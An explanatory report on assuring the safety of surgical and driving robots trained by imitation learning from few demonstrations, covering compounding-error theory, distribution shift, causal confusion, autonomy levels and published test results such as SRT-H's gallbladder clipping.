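# Safety assurance of surgical and driving robots that learn from few demonstrations

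## Learned robot policies and what it means to assure their safety

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Engineers used to write these programs by hand, but many now train them on demonstrations, each a recording of an expert doing the task. Training a policy to reproduce the expert's actions is called imitation learning. Safety assurance means determining whether a policy is acceptably safe for a stated use and presenting the evidence so that others can check it. This is harder for learned policies because nobody has specified what the robot should do in situations missing from the recordings.

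Surgeons in the United States perform more than 750,000 gallbladder removals a year, according to *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Partway through the operation, the surgeon closes two small tubes with clips, the cystic duct (which carries bile) and the cystic artery, and cuts each tube between its clips. Suppose a robot has learned the clipping step from a few hundred recordings, or a few dozen, and is then used on a patient whose artery runs across the duct, an arrangement that none of the recordings showed. The robot will still produce a next movement, because that is all a policy does, and a clip on the wrong structure can badly injure the patient.

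Learned driving systems have far more data overall than surgical robots, but few demonstrations from new places or of rare events. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, note that cities differ in road geometry, traffic rules, and the way road users interact at junctions and in dense traffic. The British company Wayve trains one model on recordings from its own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, together with data from carmakers and other fleets. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking that model through 90 cities with human supervision. The company had no earlier data for 14% of those cities and only sparse data from partners for another 47%.

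Company statements can blur this distinction. In a February 2026 statement published by its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve reported driving "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities, meaning without city-specific tuning beforehand. That is a weaker condition than having no recordings from the city, which is what the case above requires.

### What copying an expert optimises

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on demonstrations. Engineers cut each recording into time steps and pair what the robot sensed at each step with what the expert did. They then search for the policy whose outputs lie closest to the expert's:

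$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}),\, a_{i,t}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of demonstrations, $T_i$ is the number of time steps in demonstration $i$, and $M$ is the total number of steps across all demonstrations. The observation $o_{i,t}$ is what the robot sensed at step $t$ of demonstration $i$, and $a_{i,t}$ is the action the expert took at that step. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, often tens of millions of them. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and $\hat{\theta}$ is the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the average loss.

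Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, trained a robot to lift a flap of artificial tissue. For one of their policies, the observation is two camera images, six force and torque readings and fourteen joint angles, and the action is fourteen target joint angles. Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, built a policy that holds bowel for a surgeon. It receives only a pair of endoscope images, and it outputs a short sequence of small displacements of the instrument tip and a command to open or close the gripper. Its loss sums the absolute differences between the policy's displacements and the expert's, with further terms for the gripper, the phase of the task and regularisation. Behaviour cloning needs a record of the expert's actions, $a_{i,t}$, which many surgical video collections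 lack, as Hansen and colleagues point out.

This kind of loss penalises a two-millimetre error towards an artery the same as one away from it, so a policy with a low average loss can still make a few dangerous movements. The average also covers only observations from the expert's recordings, but in use the policy's own movements determine what the cameras show next, so small errors can compound.

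### Few recordings, or few settings

The objective has symbols for the number of recordings and their length, but none for the number of independent settings the recordings came from. A setting here means one combination of circumstances, such as one patient's anatomy or one city's roads. "A small number of demonstrations" can therefore mean either few recordings or many recordings from few settings.

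A hypothetical example shows why the number of settings matters more for safety than the number of demonstrations. Suppose one patient in ten has an artery lying across the duct, and a hospital records 10,000 clip placements, 1,000 on each of 10 patients. The chance that none of the 10 patients has this anatomy is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, in which case the dataset contains no examples of it. If the hospital instead recorded one placement on each of 100 patients, the chance of missing the variant would be $0.9^{100}$, or roughly 3 in 100,000. This dataset is a hundred times smaller and might well produce a clumsier robot, since repetition teaches the movement itself, but it is much more likely to include the anatomy that could lead to an injury.

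Real data can look a lot like the first hospital's. Hansen and colleagues published a collection of over 18,000 demonstrations of clipping and cutting, all from 34 pig gallbladders. It runs to about 20 hours at 30 time steps a second, or some two million pairs of observation and action. The team recorded each task several times on one organ before moving to the next task, using clips with a disabled latch and scissors that stopped short of closing so that the tissue would survive the repetitions. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, did all the demonstrations. The team left out about 10% of the organs because their anatomy was abnormal, for example because the artery crossed the duct. This is a sensible way to build a first dataset, but more recordings under the same protocol would not supply the excluded anatomy.

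Whether two circumstances count as different depends on the hazard. Abdelaal and colleagues recorded 60 demonstrations and changed the position, orientation and height of the tissue between them, but they used one silicone sample throughout. Their data therefore cover many settings for learning to find the tissue, but only one for learning how hard to pull, because the stiffness never changed. Mazza and colleagues trained their policy on fewer than 150 demonstrations in a model of an abdomen, which cover few settings for either task. They attribute the scarcity of data to ethical and regulatory limits, the cost of operating-room time and expert surgeons, and the fact that nobody may repeat an operation merely to collect data. These constraints are hard to remove through engineering.

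Driving datasets have the same weakness at a larger scale. The standard protocol for nuScenes, a public driving dataset, uses scenes from Singapore and Boston for both training and evaluation. *CityGen* (2026) points out that this does not explicitly test how well a model performs in a new city. Adding more scenes from the same two cities would not change that.

This problem is generally called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Wang and colleagues define it precisely for driving by treating a city as a probability distribution. They first draw a stretch of road from the city's map, then draw a traffic scenario for it, which specifies how many vehicles there are, where they start and where they are going. Moving the car to another city changes the distributions of both roads and traffic scenarios. The surgical equivalent is to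 draw a patient, then the state of that patient's tissue when the robot begins.

### Who is watching

The damage a wrong movement does depends partly on whether a supervisor can stop it. The supervisor is the surgeon, driver or remote operator expected to notice an error and take over. Surgery and driving both use numbered levels of autonomy to describe how work is divided between human and robot.

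In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a five-level scale called LASR to classify the 49 surgical robots they found that had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of December 2023. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Levels 4 or 5. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, describes the surgeon's role at each level. For road vehicles, the common reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines levels from 0 to 5.

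| Level | Surgical robot (LASR) | Who watches | Road vehicle (SAE) | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not on this scale | – | No sustained automation | Driver |
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | Surgeon | Steers or controls speed | Driver |
| 2 | Performs automated actions for one specific task | Surgeon | Steers and controls speed | Driver |
| 3 | Plans for the individual patient and carries out the plan | Surgeon, ready to intervene | Does all the driving in limited conditions | System; the user must take over on request |
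| 4 | Performs a whole procedure with minimal human intervention | Mainly the system | Does all the driving in limited conditions and needs no human fallback | System |
| 5 | Operates with no human involvement | System | Does all the driving wherever a person could | System |

Level 3 automation involves different human duties in surgery and driving. One of the Level 3 surgical robots mills bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool throughout. A Level 3 car performs the entire driving task, and the person only has to be ready to respond. In how much human monitoring it requires, a Level 3 surgical robot is closer to a Level 2 car, whose driver must monitor the road the whole time and, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, be prepared to take over without warning.

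Even within surgery, sources assign autonomy levels differently. *Surgery 4.0* puts autonomous bone milling at Level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at Level 3, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. A level is therefore hard to interpret without its scale. It may be more useful to consider each function separately, as an international technical report on medical equipment does. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises the report's four functions as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. A learned clipping policy would take over execution, so assurance would need to address who monitors it and whether they have time to act. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation from the FDA's device centre, Agler (2026)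 lists among the risks of autonomy that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.

A level also describes how a system is designed to be used, which may differ from what people do. SAE International assigns roles by what is expected of each person, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The law can also require someone to watch. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that in September 2026 Wayve's cars on Uber's London service still had a human in the driver's seat, because they operate under private-hire licences that require one.

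A robot's level of autonomy also doesn't measure its risk. Lee and colleagues stress that risk depends on the procedure. One of the three most autonomous robots on their list harvests hair follicles, while a Level 2 robot working beside an artery could do much more harm.

### Finishing the task and doing no harm

Most published results for learned policies are success rates, but studies define success differently. Mazza and colleagues had three clinically trained reviewers judge from the final frame of each run whether two graspers held the bowel with enough tension on it. A run could therefore pass even if it bruised the bowel before the final frame. Abdelaal and colleagues were stricter, and counted a run as a failure if excessive force damaged the tissue. Wang and colleagues counted a driving run as successful if the car came within a set distance of its goal in the time allowed. Their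 definition of success does not include collisions, which they penalised in training and counted under a separate measure of realism.

A success rate can also count a near miss as a success. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a gallbladder-clipping policy with a second, higher-level policy that issues corrections. A video on the *SRT-H* project page (2025) shows the clip applier heading for both tubes at once before a correction redirects it to one. To judge safety, one would also want to know how often this occurs and what happens when the correction comes late.

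A robot can also fail at its task without hurting anyone. One that cannot find the duct may stop and wait, which is harmless if stopping is safe at that moment (on a motorway it may not be). Assurance is mainly about hazardous failures, which are those that can injure someone. A policy's success rate can improve while its rate of hazardous failure gets worse, for instance if it continues in cases where an earlier version would have stopped.

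An assurance argument therefore has to answer a different question from the one a success rate answers: how often will this policy cause harm, in which conditions, and how do we know? "Which conditions" refers to the operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Driving standards call it the operational design domain. The first two parts of the question fit in one line:

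$$R = \sum_{s} p(s)\,h(s)$$

The sum runs over the settings $s$ in the operating domain. Here $R$ is the overall rate of harm, $p(s)$ is the share of uses that take place in setting $s$, and $h(s)$ is the chance that the policy injures someone in one use there. If a tenth of patients in the invented hospital have the crossed artery, and the policy harms 1 in 20 of them but 1 in 10,000 patients with ordinary anatomy, the overall rate is about 1 in 200. Nearly all of the harm then falls on patients whose anatomy the recordings never contained. Even extensive testing on ordinary anatomy would not reveal the harm to these patients.

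A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated operating domain. It has to answer the question "How do we know?" The hospital could narrow the domain by declaring the robot fit for ordinary anatomy only, which would lower the rate to 1 in 10,000 if screening caught every patient with a crossed artery before the robot started. If screening misses one such patient in ten, the rate among the patients the robot does treat is about 1 in 1,500, more than six times as high. The safety case would therefore need evidence about the screening as well as about the policy.

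## Why a copied skill fails outside the settings it was learned in

The robot in the invented hospital harms patients with a crossed artery because no recording showed one. A policy can also fail on anatomy that the recordings did show, through compounding error. A small error can lead to a view that the recordings don't include, where the policy is more likely to err again.

### Small errors that feed back

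Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs something between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the policy's action at step $t$ differs from the expert's, measured in the situations the expert gets into, and let $\varepsilon$ be its average over the task. Until its first wrong action, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so $\varepsilon_t$ still applies. After that it may be somewhere no recording covers, and the derivation assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. This gives

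$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\hat\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's.

If $T=500$, which is about 17 seconds at 30 steps a second, and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. The expected number of extra steps lost to errors can still reach 250, half the task. If each error affected only one step and did not lead to others, the expected number would be $T\varepsilon=0.5$.

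A policy loses the full 250 steps on average only if its errors follow an unlucky pattern. For example, an average error rate of 0.001 over 500 steps could mean a 50% chance of getting the first action wrong and no other errors, in a task where a wrong start ruins everything. If the policy is instead equally likely to err at every step, and still never recovers, it has a 39% chance of going wrong at some point and loses about 107 steps on average. That is still more than 200 times the 0.5 steps it would lose if errors did not affect later steps.

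Many mistakes are recoverable. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replaced the worst-case assumption with $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost over a task of $T$ steps is then at most $uT\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into. If the expert can always recover within ten steps and $\varepsilon'$ is 0.001, the extra cost over a 500-step task is at most 5 steps. $u$ is small when a grasper has drifted a millimetre in open space. It is as large as the cost scale allows when scissors close on the wrong duct or a car pulls out in front of a lorry.

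Ross and colleagues lower $\varepsilon'$ with a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it run. An expert then supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the policy encountered. The engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Extra laps by the expert did not help ordinary behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

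DAgger needs an unfinished policy to make real mistakes, and the early rounds are likely to be the worst. This is acceptable in a racing game, where a kart that falls off the track is put back in the middle, but not with a patient or a pedestrian. Labelling is also awkward, since a surgeon would have to state, frame by frame, how far they would have moved an instrument they were not holding. In a less risky version, the expert watches and takes over when something goes wrong, as safety drivers do. But a driver who takes over early enough to be safe never shows how to recover from a more serious error. Surgical teams can collect corrections on artificial tissue or ex vivo (on tissue removed from the body), but these settings differ from surgery on live patients.

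### What decides how fast errors grow

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound treats the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) obtained a more encouraging result for a given number of demonstrations. They analysed policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the expert did, and bounded the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. With $n$ demonstrations, this chance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, however long the task is. If the total cost of a run has a fixed cap, the extra cost does not grow with $T$. If every step can add its own cost, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

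This result holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the family of policies the engineers search includes one that behaves exactly like the expert. The policy must also reuse the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task does not need a more complicated policy. In the team's experiments, performance did not fall with length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but it did for a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences are harder to get right. A whole surgical operation is probably more like the bracket task, because a longer operation contains new kinds of step. The guarantee also loosens in proportion to the complexity of the policy family divided by $n$. If complexity is measured by simply counting parameters, the result gives no useful guarantee for a network with tens of millions of them and 150 demonstrations.

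The other obstacle is that surgical and driving actions are continuous. A policy can press the same button as the expert, but it will never match a displacement to the last fraction of a millimetre, so by Foster and colleagues' measure it departs from the expert immediately. What matters then is whether small deviations shrink or grow. *SegDiff* (2026) includes a derivation of the standard recursion:

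$$e_{t+1}\;\le\;\tilde L\,e_t+L_a\,\delta$$

Here $e_t$ is the distance from the expert's path at step $t$, $\delta$ is the size of the policy's error in each action, and $L_a$ is how strongly an action error displaces the robot. The factor $\tilde L$ combines how the physical system passes on a deviation and how the policy reacts to it. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 mm and $L_a$ is 1. After 500 steps, the largest possible deviation is about 1 mm if $\tilde L$ is 0.99, 5 mm if it is 1, and 14 cm if it is 1.01. The recordings alone may not be enough to tell which case applies, because $\tilde L$ depends on how the policy reacts in places the expert never went.

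Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that imitating an expert can fail badly even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away quickly by themselves. They constructed pairs of systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the two systems apart. A learner that copies the expert closely therefore risks destabilising the system it is in, and its error grows exponentially with the length of the task. In a simulation of one such case, sending no commands worked better than every learned policy.

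The proof covers smooth policies that look only at the current state and have at most a simple kind of randomness. Its result need not hold for more elaborate policies, or when demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that in unstable systems, such as a skidding car, where disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can rule out exponential error growth. Both results concern worst cases. The walking robot of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the length of the task.

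The theories disagree less than they appear to. Foster and colleagues assume that a policy can match the expert exactly with high probability, which Simchowitz and colleagues show is unattainable for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. Many recent robot policies round actions to a fixed set of values, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that deviations can still accumulate without limit unless the system is stable enough.

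One popular way to limit compounding errors is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of movements and the robot carries them all out before the policy receives a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. They argue that robots which take position commands are often stable in this sense, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position.

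Measurements give this assumption only partial support. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, perturbed single actions in recordings of twelve simulated manipulation tasks. In at most 5.5% of the recorded states on any task, the resulting deviation clearly shrank over 24 steps. It clearly grew in between 3% and 31% of them, most often in a task that requires precise insertion. In the remaining states, the change was too small or uncertain to classify. Giving the policy a new observation after every step rarely turned growth into shrinkage. However, the deviations grew mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off, which is much milder than the exponential worst case.

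Chunking also has a drawback during surgery. In Park and Levine's *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), policies that took a new observation at every step failed almost completely on two simulated tasks, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. At the benchmark's usual 50 steps a second, those policies ran for half a second without a new observation. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* that continuing a planned movement while tissue slips or deforms can cause severe injury, and they propose cutting chunks short when the prediction looks unstable.

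### Relying on the wrong cue

A policy can reproduce the expert's actions by relying on something that accompanies them but does not cause them, an error called causal confusion. One example is the copycat problem. Experts move smoothly, so the previous action is often the best predictor of the next one, and a policy can achieve a low loss by continuing whatever it was doing.

Driving has the clearest examples. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a driving policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. Most of that driving is uneventful, so the car's current speed explains most of its future speed. A policy that learns this shortcut holds its speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A policy can also learn to steer straight at the target points that mark the intended route, even when one lies off the road, because that is easier than interpreting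 the camera image.

KE:SAI addresses this by limiting the network's access to inputs it could use as shortcuts. The network first learns to interpret images, then to drive with access to the speed but no target points, and finally to follow target points. Even in the last stage, the engineers hide each of the three points 91% of the time, so about three-quarters of the training examples have none.

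More data of the same kind may not help. Park and Levine trained policies on unlimited new simulated demonstrations and gave some of the policies the previous 24 states as well as the current one. Those given the earlier states fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse. One possible explanation is causal confusion. Another is that a policy with more inputs is more likely to encounter an unfamiliar one. The experiment does not distinguish between the two.

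A surgical policy that reads joint angles and outputs target joint angles can learn a similar shortcut, since the next target is usually close to the current angles. If tissue snags, a policy relying on this shortcut continues the copied motion. The recording protocol can also introduce shortcuts. Hansen and colleagues' data include repeated clipping of the same organ. If this left a faint crease, a policy could learn to aim for the crease. It would do well on held-out recordings from the same organs but could fail on a new patient, whose organ would have no such crease.

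### When the scene changes

Distribution shift covers several kinds of change, and it helps to sort them by whether the expert's recorded action would still be right.

| What changes | In surgery | In driving | Is the expert's recorded action still right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Thin smoke, traces of blood, different lighting | Night, low sun, dirt on the lens | Yes, if the policy still recognises the scene |
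| Geometry | An artery across the duct, a moved endoscope | An unfamiliar junction, a camera mounted higher | Often not |
| Dynamics | Stiffer or more fragile tissue | A wet road, a heavier vehicle | It may look right but have a different effect |

A copied skill tolerates changes in appearance best, up to a point. Blood that only reddens the image doesn't move the duct, so the same motion can still work. But if blood covers the artery, the robot can't see it and may need to stop and clear the view, which it would not learn from demonstrations of clean clip placements.

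A learned policy can miss its target if the camera moves. Suppose a surgical policy was trained with the endoscope at one fixed angle and outputs displacements in the robot's coordinates. If a nurse remounts the endoscope rotated 30 degrees about its axis and nobody recalibrates, a 10 mm movement ends about 5 mm from where it should. A driving policy can fail in a new city because a manoeuvre it learned elsewhere may be illegal at some junctions or lead into oncoming traffic. A very large dataset makes this less likely at common junction layouts, but it will still contain few demonstrations of rare ones.

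Changes in dynamics are harder to see because the image may look normal. A car braking from 50 km/h needs roughly 14 m to stop with good grip and 28 m with half the grip. A policy that has copied when drivers brake on dry roads will brake too late on slippery ones. In surgery, the force from a given pull depends on how far and how fast the instrument moves and on what else is holding the tissue. A pull that was safe in the demonstrations may therefore tear another patient's tissue.

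These changes can also cause errors to compound. Stiffer tissue moves less than expected when the robot pulls it, so the next image is different, and the policy may respond by pulling again.

### The recoveries nobody recorded

Experts make few mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from one. Ross and colleagues saw this in a second game, Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The policy that copied it often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because no demonstration began from that position. More demonstrations from the same expert did not help.

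A surgeon who places every clip cleanly never shows a robot how to free a clip applier that has caught on a fold of tissue. Large driving fleets record more corrections, because drivers often correct small drifts within a lane, but they still have few recordings of a driver recovering from a skid or from entering the wrong side of a road.

Asking experts to include mistakes can backfire, because behaviour cloning copies the mistake along with the recovery. In *Diffusion Stabilizer Policy for Automated Surgical Robot Manipulations*, Ho, Hu and colleagues mixed clean simulated recordings with ones in which the robot failed and tried again. With one kind of failed attempt, a standard policy picked up a needle in 19% of runs. Discarding recorded actions that differed too much from the predictions of a policy trained on clean data raised this to 60%. But on a gauze-retrieval task, with another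 kind of failed attempt, the same filter lowered success from 65% to 39%. This is probably because recoveries also differ from what a policy trained only on clean runs predicts, so the filter may remove them too.

Engineers can instead disturb the expert's movements slightly during recording, so the data show the expert correcting small deviations. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially even where chunking is not enough, and without DAgger's repeated rounds. In simulation, it worked about as well as more elaborate methods. The method is practical on artificial tissue or a test track, but shaking a surgeon's instrument beside a patient's artery would be hard to justify, and small disturbances only teach the robot to recover from small deviations.

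### Why low error on recordings can mislead

Developers usually check a policy on held-out recordings, which they kept back from training. This is an open-loop test, because the policy's outputs have no effect on what it sees next. It estimates the quantity on the left, while safety depends on something closer to the one on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(\hat\pi(o),\pi^*(o))\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{o\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\big[\ell(\hat\pi(o),\pi^*(o))\big]$$

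Both sides use the same loss $\ell$, but the observations $o$ come from the expert's runs ($d_{\pi^*}$) on the left and from the policy's own runs ($d_{\hat\pi}$) on the right. Held-out recordings don't show what the policy does once it has drifted, so a low loss on the left does not usefully bound the loss on the right without further assumptions, such as those in the theory above.

In simulation, Park and Levine found large gaps between a policy's error on held-out data and its success rate. In one comparison, they gave policies the same information but scaled the inputs differently. The policies had nearly identical errors on training and held-out data, yet their success rates differed widely. In another, success kept rising long after held-out error began to worsen, so a developer who stopped training at the lowest held-out error would have chosen a much weaker policy. Comparing the policy's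 actions with the expert's in situations the policy had reached itself was a better guide to success. This is easy with a scripted expert in a simulator, but elsewhere it has the same difficulties as DAgger, which also needs the expert's actions in those situations.

How developers choose the held-out recordings also matters. Hansen and colleagues' collection averages about 530 demonstrations per organ. If a developer holds out a tenth of them at random, almost every test recording will have hundreds of recordings from the same organ in the training data. Holding out whole organs would at least test performance on new anatomy, although the test would still be open-loop.

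Averaging over all steps also hides failures at the most important ones. If closing the clip takes 10 of 500 steps, a policy that gets all 10 wrong and the rest right still agrees with the expert 98% of the time.

### What pretraining and data augmentation can repair

Pretraining means training a network on other, usually larger, data before it is trained on the demonstrations. It helps most with appearance, since a network trained on many endoscope images is more likely to recognise a duct through thin smoke. It can also steer a policy away from bad shortcuts, as in KE:SAI's staged training. But even if the policy can recognise an artery that crosses the duct, it still has to learn from the demonstrations where to put the clip, unless the pretraining data include relevant actions.

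Data augmentation means altering recorded examples to make new ones, and it works when the engineer knows the right action for the altered example. The expert's action is still correct after a change in brightness or colour. If the engineer shifts a car's camera view sideways by half a metre, simple geometry gives a reasonable steering correction, so augmentation can supply some of the examples of recovery that the demonstrations lack. Soft tissue is harder because the right correction depends on how the tissue would have moved, and predicting that requires a trustworthy model of its mechanics. For the crossed artery, an engineer might be able to generate convincing images of the anatomy, but would still need a surgeon to show where the clips go.

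## Surgical robots trained from few demonstrations: methods and test results

Because surgical demonstrations are scarce, engineers try to design policies that learn more from each one. Many of these policies build on Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a network of about 52 million parameters that predicts a chunk of movements from the current camera images. During training, a second network compresses the expert's recorded chunk into a short code. The code can capture differences between demonstrations that the images don't explain, such as a wider or faster approach. In use there is no recording to compress, so engineers set the code to its average value, and the policy always gives the same output for the same images.

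A diffusion policy starts from a chunk of random movements and refines it step by step into movements an expert might have made. This helps when there is more than one good way to do a task. If half the experts pass a vessel on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise average error may steer between the two and hit the vessel, whereas a diffusion policy can settle on one side. But the refinement takes time. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four policies that grasp a suture thread for a surgeon. The diffusion policy averaged 28 seconds per attempt, with frequent stops and small adjustments, while ACT averaged 14.

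The other two policies in that comparison were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from networks already trained on images and text. The larger one, π0, has about 3.5 billion parameters and was pretrained partly on recordings from many kinds of robot. Wang and colleagues froze the part that processes images and text and trained only the part that produces movements. π0 took 7 seconds per attempt.

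### Relative movements on the da Vinci robot

The da Vinci surgical robot measures the position of its own instruments inaccurately. This barely affects a surgeon, who watches the screen and keeps moving until the instrument is in the right place, but it can ruin a policy that outputs absolute positions. The Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT), the 2024 predecessor of SRT-H, avoids the problem by outputting movements relative to where the instrument is now. If the true position is $p_t$ and the robot's reading is off by a constant $b$, the error cancels:

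$$(p_{t+1}+b)-(p_t+b)=p_{t+1}-p_t$$

Suppose the reading was off by 5 mm during the demonstrations and is off by 12 mm in the same direction after someone repositions the arm. An absolute command would miss by 7 mm, while a relative one would be unaffected. The drawback of relative commands is that the policy has to judge the remaining distance from the images.

He, Guo and colleagues (2025) write in *Cosmos-H-Surgical* that SRT achieved high success rates on basic tasks. A Johns Hopkins University press release, reprinted by Neuroscience News as *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*, lists these tasks as handling a needle, lifting tissue and suturing. Each took only a few seconds.

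### Dividing a longer task

SRT-H extends this to a 17-step procedure by dividing the decisions between two networks, a high-level planner and a low-level policy. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, every 3 seconds the planner takes the five latest endoscope frames and produces an instruction for the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also flags whether the robot needs correcting and, if so, produces a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The policy receives one of these instructions, along with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments' wrists. It predicts about two seconds of movement and carries out the first 20 or 30 time steps before predicting again.

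Kim and colleagues also recorded recoveries, which ordinary demonstrations lack. The operator deliberately put the robot into a failed state, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then showed how to recover. The correction flag separates these recordings from normal ones in training, so the low-level policy learns to recover in response to a corrective instruction. The team also applied a version of DAgger to the planner, where an expert only has to supply a phrase instead of exact movements.

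The bowel-holding policy of Mazza and colleagues divides its task inside a single network. The task has five phases: waiting, approaching and grasping the bowel, holding it still, retracting it and maintaining tension. The surgeon points to a spot with one instrument, and the robot grasps there and holds until the surgeon has taken the other end. For each phase $h$, a separate sub-network proposes a movement $\mu_h$. A classifier estimates the probability $\pi_h$ that the task is in that phase, and the robot carries out the weighted average:

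$$\hat a=\sum_{h=1}^{5}\pi_h\,\mu_h$$

During training, the team supplied the correct phase at each step, which it worked out automatically from the gripper's state and the instrument's speed. This kept each sub-network specialised. But averaging the sub-networks' outputs can make the robot move when it should hold still. If the classifier is evenly split between holding and retracting, and the retracting sub-network proposes 2 mm, the robot moves 1 mm. It would then pull on the bowel, perhaps before the surgeon has gripped the other end. The classifier was accurate on held-out recordings, but that is weak evidence of how it behaves once the robot has drifted.

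### What the closed-loop tests found

All the results below come from closed-loop tests on physical robots, but the tasks, amounts of data and help from people differ a lot.

| Task | Demonstrations | Tested on | Successes | People's part in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder clipping and cutting (SRT-H) | 16,000–18,000, from 34 pig gallbladders | 8 other pig gallbladders, ex vivo | 8 of 8 | Load clips and change tools |
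| Bowel retraction | 120, in one model abdomen | The same model | 17 of 20 | Surgeon points and holds the other end |
| Bowel retraction | The same 120 | The same model, altered conditions | 13 of 20 | As above |
| Bowel retraction | The same 120 | Pig bowel, ex vivo | 12 of 15 | As above |
| Bowel retraction | 170, including 50 from varied camera angles | The same model, new camera angles | 18 of 22 | As above |
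| Suture following | 160, on a silicone skin pad | A silicone pad | 10–15 of 20, depending on the policy | Hold the thread still |
| Suture following (π0) | The same 160 | A silicone pad, with a surgeon suturing | 23 of 25 stitches | Surgeon may nudge the thread |

SRT-H has the best result and by far the most data. The project page gives about 18,000 demonstrations, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives roughly 16,000. The training data covers 34 organs and the test covers eight, and these numbers are more informative than the demonstration count for judging performance on a new patient. SRT-H succeeded in all eight attempts, which is still compatible with a failure rate of around 30%.

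The robot also needed many corrections. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, or about 48 times across the 136 steps of the test. Correcting a missed grasp takes a few seconds, but a clip that has closed on both tubes may already have done damage, so the planner's decisions matter. In the team's evaluation, the planner correctly flagged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time and chose the right one of 18 kinds of correction 70% of the time. It makes a decision every 3 seconds, or 100 in a five-minute procedure. If the 95% accuracy held in use, about five of those flags would be wrong, some calling for needless corrections and others missing an error.

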